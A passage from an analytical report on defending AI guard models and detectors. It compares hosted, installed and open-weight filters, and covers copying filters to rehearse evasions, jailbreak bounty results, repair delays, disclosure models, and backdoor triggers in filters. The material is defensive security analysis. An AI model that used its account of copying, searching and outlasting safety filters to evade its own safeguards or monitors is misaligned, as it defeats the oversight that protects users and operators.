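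The copies differ more clearly from the originals on other measures. On jailbreak prompts, GPT-4o gave the answers of ChatGPT's copy a harm score of 0.375, compared with 0.170 for ChatGPT itself. The gap was smaller for Qwen3 (0.520 for the copy and 0.390 for the original) and smallest for DeepSeek (0.480 and 0.450). Two other scoring models also rated all three copies as more permissive than the originals. A more permissive copy is poor for rehearsal because it passes inputs that the original would block.

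Yao and colleagues did not test whether inputs that got past the copies also got past the originals. Their "transferability" test trained a copy on one of two prompt sets and tested it on the other. The study shows that imitating a chatbot's general caution is cheap, but not that the imitation helps an attacker evade the real system.

### Proofpoint's email scores

In 2019 researchers showed that outsiders could copy part of the security company Proofpoint's commercial email filter. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, Proofpoint included scores in email headers. Anyone who collected enough scores could train a copy, use it to learn what affected the score, and write malicious emails that scored better. MITRE's record, *CVE-2019-20634*, links to the researchers' code and conference slides.

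The attacker didn't necessarily need a customer account. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that if a customer's mail system bounced a message sent to an invalid address, the bounce could include the score. Proofpoint advised customers to reject such messages earlier.

Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity. It said that the copied score was an intermediate one, not used directly to block spam, that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also had a newer engine that scored messages differently for each recipient. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and neither Proofpoint nor NIST gives a success rate for emails prepared on the copy. But the argument is reasonable, since a copy of one component trained on old scores predicts poorly how the whole system will behave today.

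### What countermeasures cost honest users

Providers can make copying harder by withholding scores. In Oliynyk and colleagues' review, every study that compared the two found that scores produced better copies than labels alone. Rigaki and Garcia still reached about 97% to 99% agreement using only labels, so withholding scores doesn't prevent copying. Proofpoint let customers remove the score headers and said this didn't make the filter less effective, though customers lost a way to see the results in other services. The loss may be greater with other products, because without scores a company can't choose its own threshold or send the most doubtful cases to an analyst first. As a compromise, providers can round the scores or add noise to them, which leaves customers with some of this information.

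Delaying answers may even encourage copying, because delays slow down an attacker who searches on the product itself, as Rigaki and Garcia point out. They sent their copying queries in four rounds. If an attacker submitted each round all at once, an hour's delay would add only a few hours. The same delay would make honest users wait an hour for an email or for permission to open a file.

Query monitoring has fewer signs of an attack to detect here than in a direct search. The attacker can copy a detector using varied, genuine files instead of a series of near-identical ones, and 4,000 queries is less than 1% of the 660,000 that AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, three of which monitor queries, against six ways of copying language models. The defences' effectiveness depended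 on the attack, so a provider can't assume that a defence that stops one method will stop another. Storing queries for monitoring also reduces privacy, and the monitoring could wrongly flag a security team that is testing the product with an unusual mix of files.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists ownership verification as another main type of defence. The provider hides a mark in its answers so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. This may help against a competitor that sells a copy, but not against an attacker who keeps the copy private, since the provider would need access to the copy to check it.

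Contractual bans on copying probably have a similar limitation. They let a provider close accounts or sue an identifiable company, but they won't deter someone who opened an account under a false name to prepare a crime. The people most likely to obey are researchers who want to study a detector's weaknesses and customers who want to train their own small filter.

### How much protection hosting still gives

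Money is hardly an obstacle to copying a hosted model, since 4,000 queries would cost $2 or less at the prices AISI paid. Hosting mainly makes the attacker's practice less reliable, because some inputs that get past the copy will fail against the original.

This loss varied widely between antivirus products. With AV3 online, 17% of files prepared on a copy got past the real product, so an attacker would need about six files per success on average. At AV4's rate of 0.1% to 0.3%, the attacker would need roughly 300 to 1,000, and would do little or no better than with unaltered malware.

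A copy is least useful when the final decision depends on things the attacker's queries don't reveal. Proofpoint, for example, scores messages by recipient, so the verdicts an attacker collects for one mailbox may not apply to the victim's. Changing the rules faster than the attacker can copy them has a similar effect. Yao and colleagues suggest changing guardrail policies over time, though they didn't test this. With either defence, the same input may get different verdicts for different people or on different days, which makes mistakes harder for customers to reproduce and report.

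Improving the detector also helps, because if it misses few attacks, even a perfect copy will show an attacker few ways past it. McFadden and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the success rate of two attacks that had full access to the detectors to below 17%. The protection weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the training hadn't covered.

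## How quickly a known miss can be repaired

Once an attacker has found an input that a filter misses, the input keeps working until the deployments the attacker cares about run a corrected filter. That period has three parts:

time exposed = time to notice + time to fix + time to install

The table uses invented numbers, in days, for a typical deployment of each kind.

| Form of release | Notice | Fix | Install | Total |
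|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 10 | 4 | under 1 hour | 14 |
| Installed closed model, automatic updates | 20 | 4 | 3 | 27 |
| Downloaded open model | 40 | 60 | 120 | 220 |

A hosted provider only has to change its own servers. An installed product updates itself, but some machines stay switched off for days. Each company that uses the open model has to hear about the new version, test it and change its own software. In this example, halving the time to fix would cut the open model's exposure by 14%, and halving the time to install would cut it by 27%. A company that never upgrades stays exposed for as long as it uses the filter.

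### Noticing a miss

When a filter misses an attack, no alarm goes off, so someone has to discover the attack another way, such as through the damage it does. Suppose each use of an attack has a 2% chance of discovery. If an attacker uses it on 100 companies, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them discovers it (1 − 0.98^100), whether the filter is hosted or open. A hosted provider that receives a complaint can then search all its customers' traffic for the same input, if it has kept the logs, and repair the filter for everyone, but a company running an open filter may fix its own copy and tell nobody.

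Companies could close some of this gap by sharing what they find, as browsers already do. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Chrome. When Google's servers confirm a phishing page that Chrome's model has flagged, they can add its address to a blocklist that Firefox, Safari and Opera also use. Companies could set up a similar service for an open prompt filter and still run the filter themselves.

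But Chrome reports only what its model catches. In April 2023 the researchers put up imitation phishing sites, without telling anyone, to see which ones Google would block. Within seven days it had blocked 51% of the ordinary login pages, but only 4 of 70 sites that used cloaking, which hides a page's real content from automated checks, and none of 70 pages without a login form. Users of an open filter would have the same problem unless they also shared attacks that the filter had missed. Meta invites people to report weaknesses in Prompt Guard and says it will look to include improvements in future versions, but it relies on volunteers for those reports.

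Sharing also reduces privacy. Chrome's reports include the address the user visited, and a report from a prompt filter might include part of a customer's email. Companies could share only a fingerprint of each missed input, but an attacker with the weights can easily make a new version of the input with a different fingerprint.

### Revising Anthropic's hosted classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are hosted guard models that screen conversations with Claude, mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Further testing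 found weaknesses that came from judging questions and answers separately.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic repaired this. Anthropic first switched to a classifier that reads each answer together with its question, which increased compute by half. To reduce the compute, it put a lighter classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the better one. It then replaced the lighter classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it is a simple calculation on internal values that Claude already produces while generating its answer.

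Paid testers attacked each version. The table counts serious misses, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious misses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
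| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and clear. False alarms fell less than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's later build of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The newest version also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

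There is less evidence on misses. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious misses in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer versions had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. Testers of the last two versions also had sample questions and larger rewards, which probably made their attacks better.

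Some repairs to hosted systems take much less work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes flaws that government testers found in its classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one attack because patching that attack alone would have left similar attacks working.

### Revising Meta's open guard models

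Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, nine months after the original. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the company trained the new version on more data, including attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. Meta also changed how the model splits text into tokens, so that odd spacing would be less likely to hide an attack, and changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text.

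On Meta's private test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old model caught 21.2% of jailbreaks and the new one caught 97.5%. Both took 92.4 milliseconds per check. A smaller new version caught 88.7% in 19.3 milliseconds. The strict threshold makes the improvement look especially large. A standard measure that covers all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. In a separate test with AI agents, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%, with the same loss of usefulness for the agents.

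As part of the revision, Meta dropped the "injection" label, which it had found too broad to be useful, and the new model flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. A company that relied on the old label to catch out-of-place commands could lose protection by upgrading, although Meta calls the new version a drop-in replacement for all uses.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released at the same time, has 12 billion parameters and judges images as well as text (Hugging Face, 2025). The text-only Llama Guard 3 had 8 billion, so a company that screens only text would need roughly 50% more computing per token after upgrading.

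Anthropic and Meta did much the same kind of work, but Anthropic could also use Claude's internal activations. A guard model that has to work with any chatbot can't rely on a probe built for one of them. But a company with an open filter can fine-tune its own copy on the attacks it has found instead of waiting nine months for Meta. Meta recommends fine-tuning on a company's own kind of data.

### Old versions that stay in use

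The 4.5 million downloads of the first Prompt Guard cover only 30 days, about 17 months after Meta released the replacement. A user's saved list on the site, Ruaneyr's *tst*, showed about 31,000 in March 2025, before that release. Downloads of the old version therefore seem to have grown about 145-fold, even though Meta tells developers to migrate.

Much of that growth may come from automated requests. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for certain files counts as a download, including requests that only check a file's details. A hundred servers each making one such request a minute would produce 4.3 million downloads in 30 days, while a company that saved the model once and ran it for a year would add almost nothing. But the figures do show that some working software still requests the old version.

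Other companies also kept offering older guard models. Microsoft's Azure catalogue still listed Meta's first Prompt Guard in June 2026. In May 2026, Cloudflare's page *llama-guard-3-8b* still had instructions for using Llama Guard 3, a year after Llama Guard 4 came out.

Developers rarely replace AI models of any kind. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use downloaded models. Of the 1,426 changes to the models in use, 88.6% were additions and 3.1% replaced one model with another. By comparison, 38.9% of changes to ordinary software libraries were updates to a newer version. Few of the models were guards, and some may have had no better successor, so the study doesn't show how many companies ignored a security fix. But Prompt Guard 2 has a different name from the original, so a program that loads the original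 by name won't receive the new version until someone edits the program.

Developers also have a good reason to hesitate before updating a model. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) notes that an update can change the model's behaviour unpredictably and introduce subtle errors. For example, software that looks for Prompt Guard's old "injection" label would never find it in the new model's output.

### Delays on users' machines

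Automatic updates remove most of this problem. Pourmohamad and colleagues found that Google can send Chrome a new phishing model and a new threshold without updating the browser itself. Across successive versions, one model's threshold went from 0.5 to about 0.9, then to 0.2, and back to 0.5.

Chrome's protection was still slow in other ways. In the 2023 test, Google blocked none of the ordinary login pages in the first 30 minutes and 10% within an hour. The median delay for sites that Chrome's own detection caught was 110 minutes, while Google later estimated that the average malicious site lasts ten minutes. These times measure how quickly Google blocked a new address, not how quickly it repaired a model.

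Updating the model also has no effect if the model never runs on the page. In a 2020 test of 300 real phishing pages, Chrome didn't classify 34% of them at all. The most common cause, in 37% of these failures, was that the model hadn't loaded.

Repairing the design took much longer. The researchers reported its weaknesses to Google in February 2021, and they were still there when tested that July. By April 2023, 26 months after the report, Chrome's own detection had begun to lead to login pages being blocked. Even with automatic updates, a fix that needs more than a new threshold can take years.

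### How attackers and customers learn of a fix

When a developer publishes a repaired open model, attackers can search it for new misses the same day and run it side by side with the old version. Any attack that only the new version blocks should still work on companies that haven't upgraded. In Meta's test, the new version blocked 97.5% of jailbreaks at the strict threshold and the old version blocked 21.2%, so at least 76% fell into this group. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the danger to companies that are slow to install it. Attackers can make the same comparison with an installed closed product if they keep a copy from before the update.

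A hosted provider can repair its filter without telling anyone. An attacker whose input stops working has to send more queries to find out what changed. But customers may not know about the repair either, and a company whose legitimate requests start failing can't go back to the old filter unless the provider still offers it. If the provider does offer old versions, some customers will keep using them, which delays the repair just as waiting for customers to install an update would.

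LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Anthropic had used hidden safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms. After the backlash, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Visible safeguards are easier to get around, so they have to block more, and Anthropic expected more false alarms while it adjusted them.

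Hosted updates can also correct false alarms for every customer at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August change that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests.

### Whether a repair removes the weakness

If an attacker can quickly find another miss, repairing the first one gains little. Suppose the attacker starts a new search after each repair. The share of time with a working attack is then

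time exposed ÷ (time exposed + time to find another miss)

If a miss in a hosted filter stays usable for 14 days and the attacker needs 30 days to find another (both figures are invented), the attacker has a working input 32% of the time. Halving the exposure to 7 days lowers this to 19%. If finding a miss in an open filter takes an hour, the attacker has a working input 99.7% of the time, even if every company installs each fix within 14 days. An attacker who keeps spare inputs would do better in both cases. Fast repairs to an open filter mainly stop people who reuse somebody else's attack and can't search for their own.

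Tests of repaired defences mostly show that some weakness remains. Chrome became much better at catching login pages but still caught none of the test pages without a login form. Testers found at least one serious miss in every version of Anthropic's classifiers. No tester in the bounty programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two versions. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks against the earlier version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

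Even so, the remaining attacks may be less useful to an attacker, because disguising a request can make the AI model behind the filter perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older system with difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, but 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The large difference between the two worried the researchers, because attackers could probably find new disguises that reduce accuracy less.

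## Whether outside scrutiny offsets the help given to attackers

Public weights help honest testers much as they help attackers. A researcher with a copy of a filter can search it for misses overnight and report them, and the developer can train the next version on them. With enough testing, an open filter might become harder to evade than a hosted one that only its provider has examined. Security researchers have argued about the same trade-off in ordinary software for decades. Two models from that debate, by the security engineer Ross Anderson and the law professor Peter Swire, help show what determines whether outside scrutiny offsets the help given to attackers.

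### Anderson's equivalence argument

Anderson set out the argument in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*. The argument starts from the finding that if engineers want a large program to run for 100,000 hours between failures, they have to test it for at least 100,000 hours.

Testing has this slow effect because testers find the easy flaws first. Suppose flaw i shows up at an average rate of E_i per hour of testing. The chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−E_i t). If the developer removes each flaw as soon as somebody finds it, the remaining flaws cause failures at a rate of

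sum over all flaws of E_i × e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. The approximation holds if flaws vary widely in difficulty, with about as many that take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000, and so on. Doubling the total testing then halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the developer keeps the code secret, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In t hours testers achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved before, so more flaws remain. But an attacker also needs λ times as long to find each one, so the attacker's rate of success per hour is

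(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

and λ cancels. Anderson quotes an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software. If λ is 5, a flaw that once took 10 minutes to find takes 50, and one that took 42 minutes takes three and a half hours, whoever is looking.

To put numbers on the whole argument, let K be 1 and let testers work for 10,000 hours. If everybody can see the code, an attacker needs 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw. If nobody outside can see it and the testers can't either, their work is worth only 2,000 hours. An attacker with the code would then need 2,000 hours, but one without it needs five times as long, which is 10,000 again. The balance shifts when only one side can see inside:

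| | Attackers can see inside | Attackers can't see inside |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can see inside | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Testers can't see inside | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

A software company benefits from the top right-hand cell when its employees test the code before customers receive a closed version. Anderson expects this benefit to fade in a large product, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do far more testing than a few dozen employees with it. The provider of a hosted detector can keep the benefit for longer, because it always has the weights and can run automated searches on them for as long as it is willing to pay for the computing.

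Publication therefore leaves a detector better protected only if it attracts a lot more testing. If a provider would do t hours of testing on a hosted model, the total on an open one must exceed λ × t. With the numbers above, that means more than 50,000 hours instead of 10,000. λ may be much larger for filters than for software. AISI's search of Anthropic's hosted classifiers cost nearly 600 times as much as the estimate for one search on an open guard, although the two searches had different aims. Even if λ were only 100, the total would have to exceed a million hours.

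### How well trained detectors fit the assumptions

Anderson's result holds for a system with many independent flaws that people discover at random and the developer repairs immediately. He presents it as an ideal case, meant to draw attention to how real systems differ from it.

Detectors certainly have enough flaws, and may have so many that testing hardly helps. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws and have a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker will use. K/t doesn't apply here because there are no easy flaws to remove first. A text filter could be in a similar position, since attackers can word a request in an enormous number of ways and need only one that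 works.

The assumption that flaws are independent fits detectors badly, although it is consistent with Eric Rescorla's research on databases of software flaws, which Anderson cites. An input that gets past a detector usually has many close variants that also get past it, and quite different inputs may succeed for the same reason. Related flaws like these can help either attackers or defenders. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs attracted little outside attention for most of their roughly 20-year history. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Stack overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, at first helped attackers in the same way, but engineers later built tools against the whole class.

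In one study, adversarial training taught a detector to block nearly all attacks from familiar families, so a report of one miss can help a developer block thousands of others. But two other defences in the same study stopped every familiar attack and let through many unfamiliar ones. A report that helps a developer block a whole family of attacks also shows attackers where to look until the fix is in place.

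People also don't find misses at random. Gradient searches target them directly, and human testers follow their own habits. Anderson notes that software can look very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, yet a second tester may quickly find several flaws. This is probably the best argument for public weights, because a developer can't know in advance whose habits will uncover misses.

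Software with many users doesn't necessarily have many testers. When Anderson was writing, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as its open competitor Linux, but both had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. If every user had tested equally well, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Prompt Guard's millions of monthly downloads are similarly poor evidence of how thoroughly anyone has examined it.

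The last assumption, that flaws are repaired immediately, wasn't true of software either. IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, according to a study Anderson cites. Delays are worse for open filters because many installations never update to the corrected version. Retraining also makes earlier testing less informative. Anderson expects most failures in a mature program to come from newly added code, and retraining can change every weight in a detector at once. The developer can rerun old attacks on the new version, but this only checks for the old misses.

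Rescorla concluded that if flaws are independent of one another, publishing and fixing them may do more harm than good, because it makes unpatched software trivially easy to attack and patched software only slightly harder. This is a serious concern for an open filter whose users upgrade slowly. A hosted provider mostly avoids it because it can replace every copy at once.

Together, these differences weaken the claim that openness helps attackers and defenders equally. A wider range of people can test an open detector, but a hosted provider keeps an advantage in access and can more quickly use what it learns.

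### Swire's model of first and repeated attacks

Swire asked when secrecy works at all. Military planners hide their defences and cryptographers publish theirs, and he wanted to explain why both might be right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article of that name, which classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

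| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrets | Information sharing |
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |

The open-source position assumes that attackers learn little from disclosure, while defenders improve their designs and share the improvements. A detector's weights fit better in Swire's information-sharing category, because they help both attackers and defenders a lot. His abstract in Farber's *Interesting article on security and disclosure* (2004) illustrates that category with sharing between the FBI and the CIA, where the owner of the information chooses who receives it.

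What decides how much secrecy is worth, in Swire's account, is how close an attack comes to being the first. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may well fall into it once. Secrecy fails if trespassers can return repeatedly, learn from each visit and tell others what they found. Swire argued that all of this was usual for firewalls, encryption and software sold to millions of people. Applied to defensive models, the same factors look like this:

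| Form of release | Number of tries | What each try teaches | How long a shared success works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Unlimited and private | Exact score and gradients | Until each user upgrades |
| Installed closed | Unlimited if offline | Verdict, and sometimes a score | Until the next effective update |
| Hosted | Limited and recorded | Verdict, and sometimes a score | Until the provider notices and repairs it |

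Even a hosted filter seldom faces a true first attack, because anyone with an account can try inputs on it. Under Swire's model, keeping the weights secret would have little value if the provider allowed unlimited queries and never examined them. But the model treats what the defender hides and how often the attacker can try as separate matters. For a trained detector they are closely connected, because anyone who has the weights can try as many inputs as they like.

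Swire suggests that defenders can make a repeated attack more like a first one by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. Changing a detector's rules or using a fresh random value for each input has a similar effect. He also contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record a visitor many times without the visitor learning where it is. This is a good reason to keep the details of account-level monitoring secret, even if a provider publishes much else. If the provider publishes the filter itself, however, attackers can rehearse against their own copy, where the provider can't monitor them.

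Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that the pit was a bad analogy for software. One of Swire's examples was a program that freezes permanently when somebody tampers with it. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004) quotes both sides of the exchange. Aitel originally argued that an attacker needs only one copy of any program and can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that attackers don't always have continuous access, for instance when the software runs on somebody else's system. He added that Aitel had accepted his main point, which was that the number of attacks makes computer security different.

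Aitel wasn't satisfied with Swire's reply. To a security researcher, he wrote, attacking a program means analysing it on one's own machine, where one can always reset it. He named web applications as one of the very few exceptions, and every hosted AI model now falls under that exception too. Aitel's objection is therefore an argument against secrecy for installed products that attackers can run offline, and it also applies to rehearsal on open weights. Swire's reply still applies to hosted models, because the provider controls the machine and can record what attackers do.

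Another critic, Shostack, questioned whether anyone could measure what attackers learn. Swire's model calls this quantity L and ranks it only as high or low. *Swire on Disclosure* warns that a defender who underestimates L will make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed that L was often hard to estimate. It is also hard to estimate what attackers learn from hosted filters. AISI's search succeeded with only "blocked" or "allowed" as feedback, even though each such response seems to reveal very little.

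### What happened after researchers disclosed software flaws

Neither model settles how much attackers and defenders gain in practice. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that discoverers revealed to everyone at once with flaws they first revealed only to software or security companies. The researchers say in an LSE Business Review article that they used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of attack.

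Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The effect was greater when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same under either policy. Mitra and Ransbotham take the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure made firms deploy countermeasures faster, so they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

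Even with an equal number of attacks, full disclosure may have done more harm because the attacks came earlier. An attack in the first week reaches more unprotected machines than the same attack two months later. The study counted alerts, which record recognised attempts rather than successful break-ins. Discoverers may also have chosen full disclosure for different kinds of flaws, which would make the comparison less reliable.

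Disclosing a software flaw is only partly comparable to publishing a defensive model's weights. Disclosure reveals one mistake, while published weights let people search for mistakes that nobody has found yet. The closest equivalent to disclosing a flaw would be publishing a working universal input, as Skylight Cyber eventually did for Cylance. A software patch also usually corrects the faulty code, while retraining a detector may leave related misses in place or create new ones.

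Even for a published universal input, the outcome would depend on how people repair the model. Attacks on the firms in the study ended sooner because the firms responded. A hosted provider can respond for all its users, so disclosure would probably cause a short burst of attacks. Users of an open filter might see the same initial burst, but the attacks would last longer because many of these users respond late or not at all.

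### What outsiders have found in open guards

Outside testers have used their access to open guards to find weaknesses. The most useful example is Young's comparison of ten public models, which showed that models could score well on public benchmarks and still do poorly on new prompts. This matters to any company that chose its filter by benchmark score, and Young didn't need a developer's permission to test for it. Hackett and colleagues also showed that several guards shared a weakness to simple disguises.

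Freedom to test also produces results that are easy to misread. Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models as if they were chatbots, alongside the ordinary gpt-oss models of the same sizes. Attacks on the smaller safeguard model succeeded 17.55% of the time in a single message and 91.84% over several exchanges, compared with 14.17% and 79.59% for the smaller ordinary model. These figures measure failures to refuse, so they are weak evidence of how well the safeguard models classify other people's messages, which is what OpenAI made them for. Cisco acknowledges this and says it ran the test because anyone can deploy the models as chatbots.

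It is much less clear whether such findings lead to repairs. Cisco's post recommends additional protections but reports no fix. Meta, by contrast, trained its second Prompt Guard on attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. Outsiders can also make repairs themselves, as *DARWIN* did by training Qwen3Guard on newly disguised prompts, but an improved copy helps only the people who install it. Public scrutiny has therefore exposed weaknesses in open guards more reliably than it has improved the models people run.

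Defenders also no longer have to wait for volunteers. Before deploying an open guard model, a company can test it with agent-designed searches such as those in *Claudini*. This could add a great deal to *t* in Anderson's formula, though attackers can run the same searches.

### A bounty on Anthropic's classifiers

Outsiders can also test a hosted model, if the provider gives them a reason to and doesn't ban them for it. Anthropic has twice invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which in that round meant a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

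A public test of a more usable version followed in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded, but Anthropic judged only one of their methods to be fully universal. Another came close. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time.

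One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is too few to give a reliable rate. If discoveries came at random, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one in about 660 hours to one in well over 100,000. But they probably didn't come at random, because all four successes came on the sixth and seventh days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Some delay is unsurprising, since participants had to work through the questions and Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day. Still, the timing fits Swire's model, in which people learn from failed attempts, better than Anderson's, in which discovery is random.

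The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the answer to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and let people continue after repeatedly triggering them. The average participant had nearly 900 chats. Under the 50-flag limit assumed earlier, an account flagged on half its queries would have lasted about 100 queries.

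Further testing after the bounty led Anthropic to rebuild the classifiers, and testers then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new version. Customers benefited without installing anything, but they have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of what testers found and how well the rebuilt classifiers worked.

Automated systems may be taking over part of the outside testers' role. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported that an automated Anthropic system outdid human participants in all but one of 24 tests and found flaws in safety classifiers within 48 hours. If a provider can buy this much testing, it depends less on volunteers to find misses, but just as much on outsiders to check its claims.

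### Testing with and without an invitation

Government institutes have had much closer access than the bounty participants. Anthropic gave the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early versions of its classifiers before release. It also gave them protected and unprotected versions of Claude, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model before trying it on a protected one. Testers could read details of the system's design, its content policy and a record of known weaknesses, and see the classifiers' scores as they worked. The teams spoke daily during critical periods.

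The testers found several kinds of attack that got past the classifiers, including universal ones, and Anthropic changed the system in response. Anthropic attributes the more sophisticated discoveries to the testers' deeper access. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the flaws they would have found as ordinary customers.

Under a similar arrangement with OpenAI, AISI has tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 system that carries out tasks on the web. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attack attempts on ChatGPT Agent before launch, and 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. AISI had special access to the system's internal reasoning. OpenAI used the findings to make repairs before release.

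AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities its testers found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find others. In Anderson's terms, the test results describe the failure rate before the latest repairs. Measuring the rate after those repairs requires a new round of testing, preferably by people who didn't take part in the first.

Some outsiders test hosted systems on their own initiative. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the protections of four leading models under identical conditions in July, by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking the protections of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The comparison covers whole systems, including each model's own tendency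 to refuse, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filters. It still shows that outsiders can rank hosted defences without seeing the weights, and that hosting a defence doesn't by itself make it expensive to beat.

Such testers can't repair the flaws they find. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's complaint that a method he had described in July for getting around Anthropic's protections still worked, and that the company didn't answer reports of its mistakes. The article presents only one side of the dispute. If the complaint is accurate, this kind of failure is familiar. Anderson describes giving a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, which the vendor spent arguing internally about which department was to blame. With an open-weight guard model, a frustrated researcher could at least publish a corrected copy.

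### What each kind of access can establish

Buyers and researchers want scrutiny to find attacks that a filter misses, but they may also want to know whether the filter treats people fairly, or whether it is still the same model that somebody tested last year. The best form of access depends on the question.

| Question | Public weights | Queries only | Auditors with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
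| Can others repeat a test exactly? | Yes | Only while the provider keeps that version | Only others with the same access |
| Does the model contain a hidden backdoor? | Testers may find one | Testers will rarely find one | Auditors may find one |
| Does it flag some groups more often? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often does it flag harmless traffic? | On the tester's own traffic | On the tester's own traffic | On all traffic, if the provider shares it |
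| Has the model changed? | Comparing files settles it | Only large changes show up | Comparing files settles it, while access lasts |

Backdoors are the strongest reason to want the weights. A backdoor is a hidden response to a secret trigger. For example, a backdoored filter might pass any message containing a particular phrase. If the trigger were three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, trying all 10^15 possibilities at ten a second would take about three million years. With the weights, a tester can use gradients to search for short additions that change many verdicts. This search may still miss a well-hidden trigger, and it will also find additions that have this effect even though nobody planted them.

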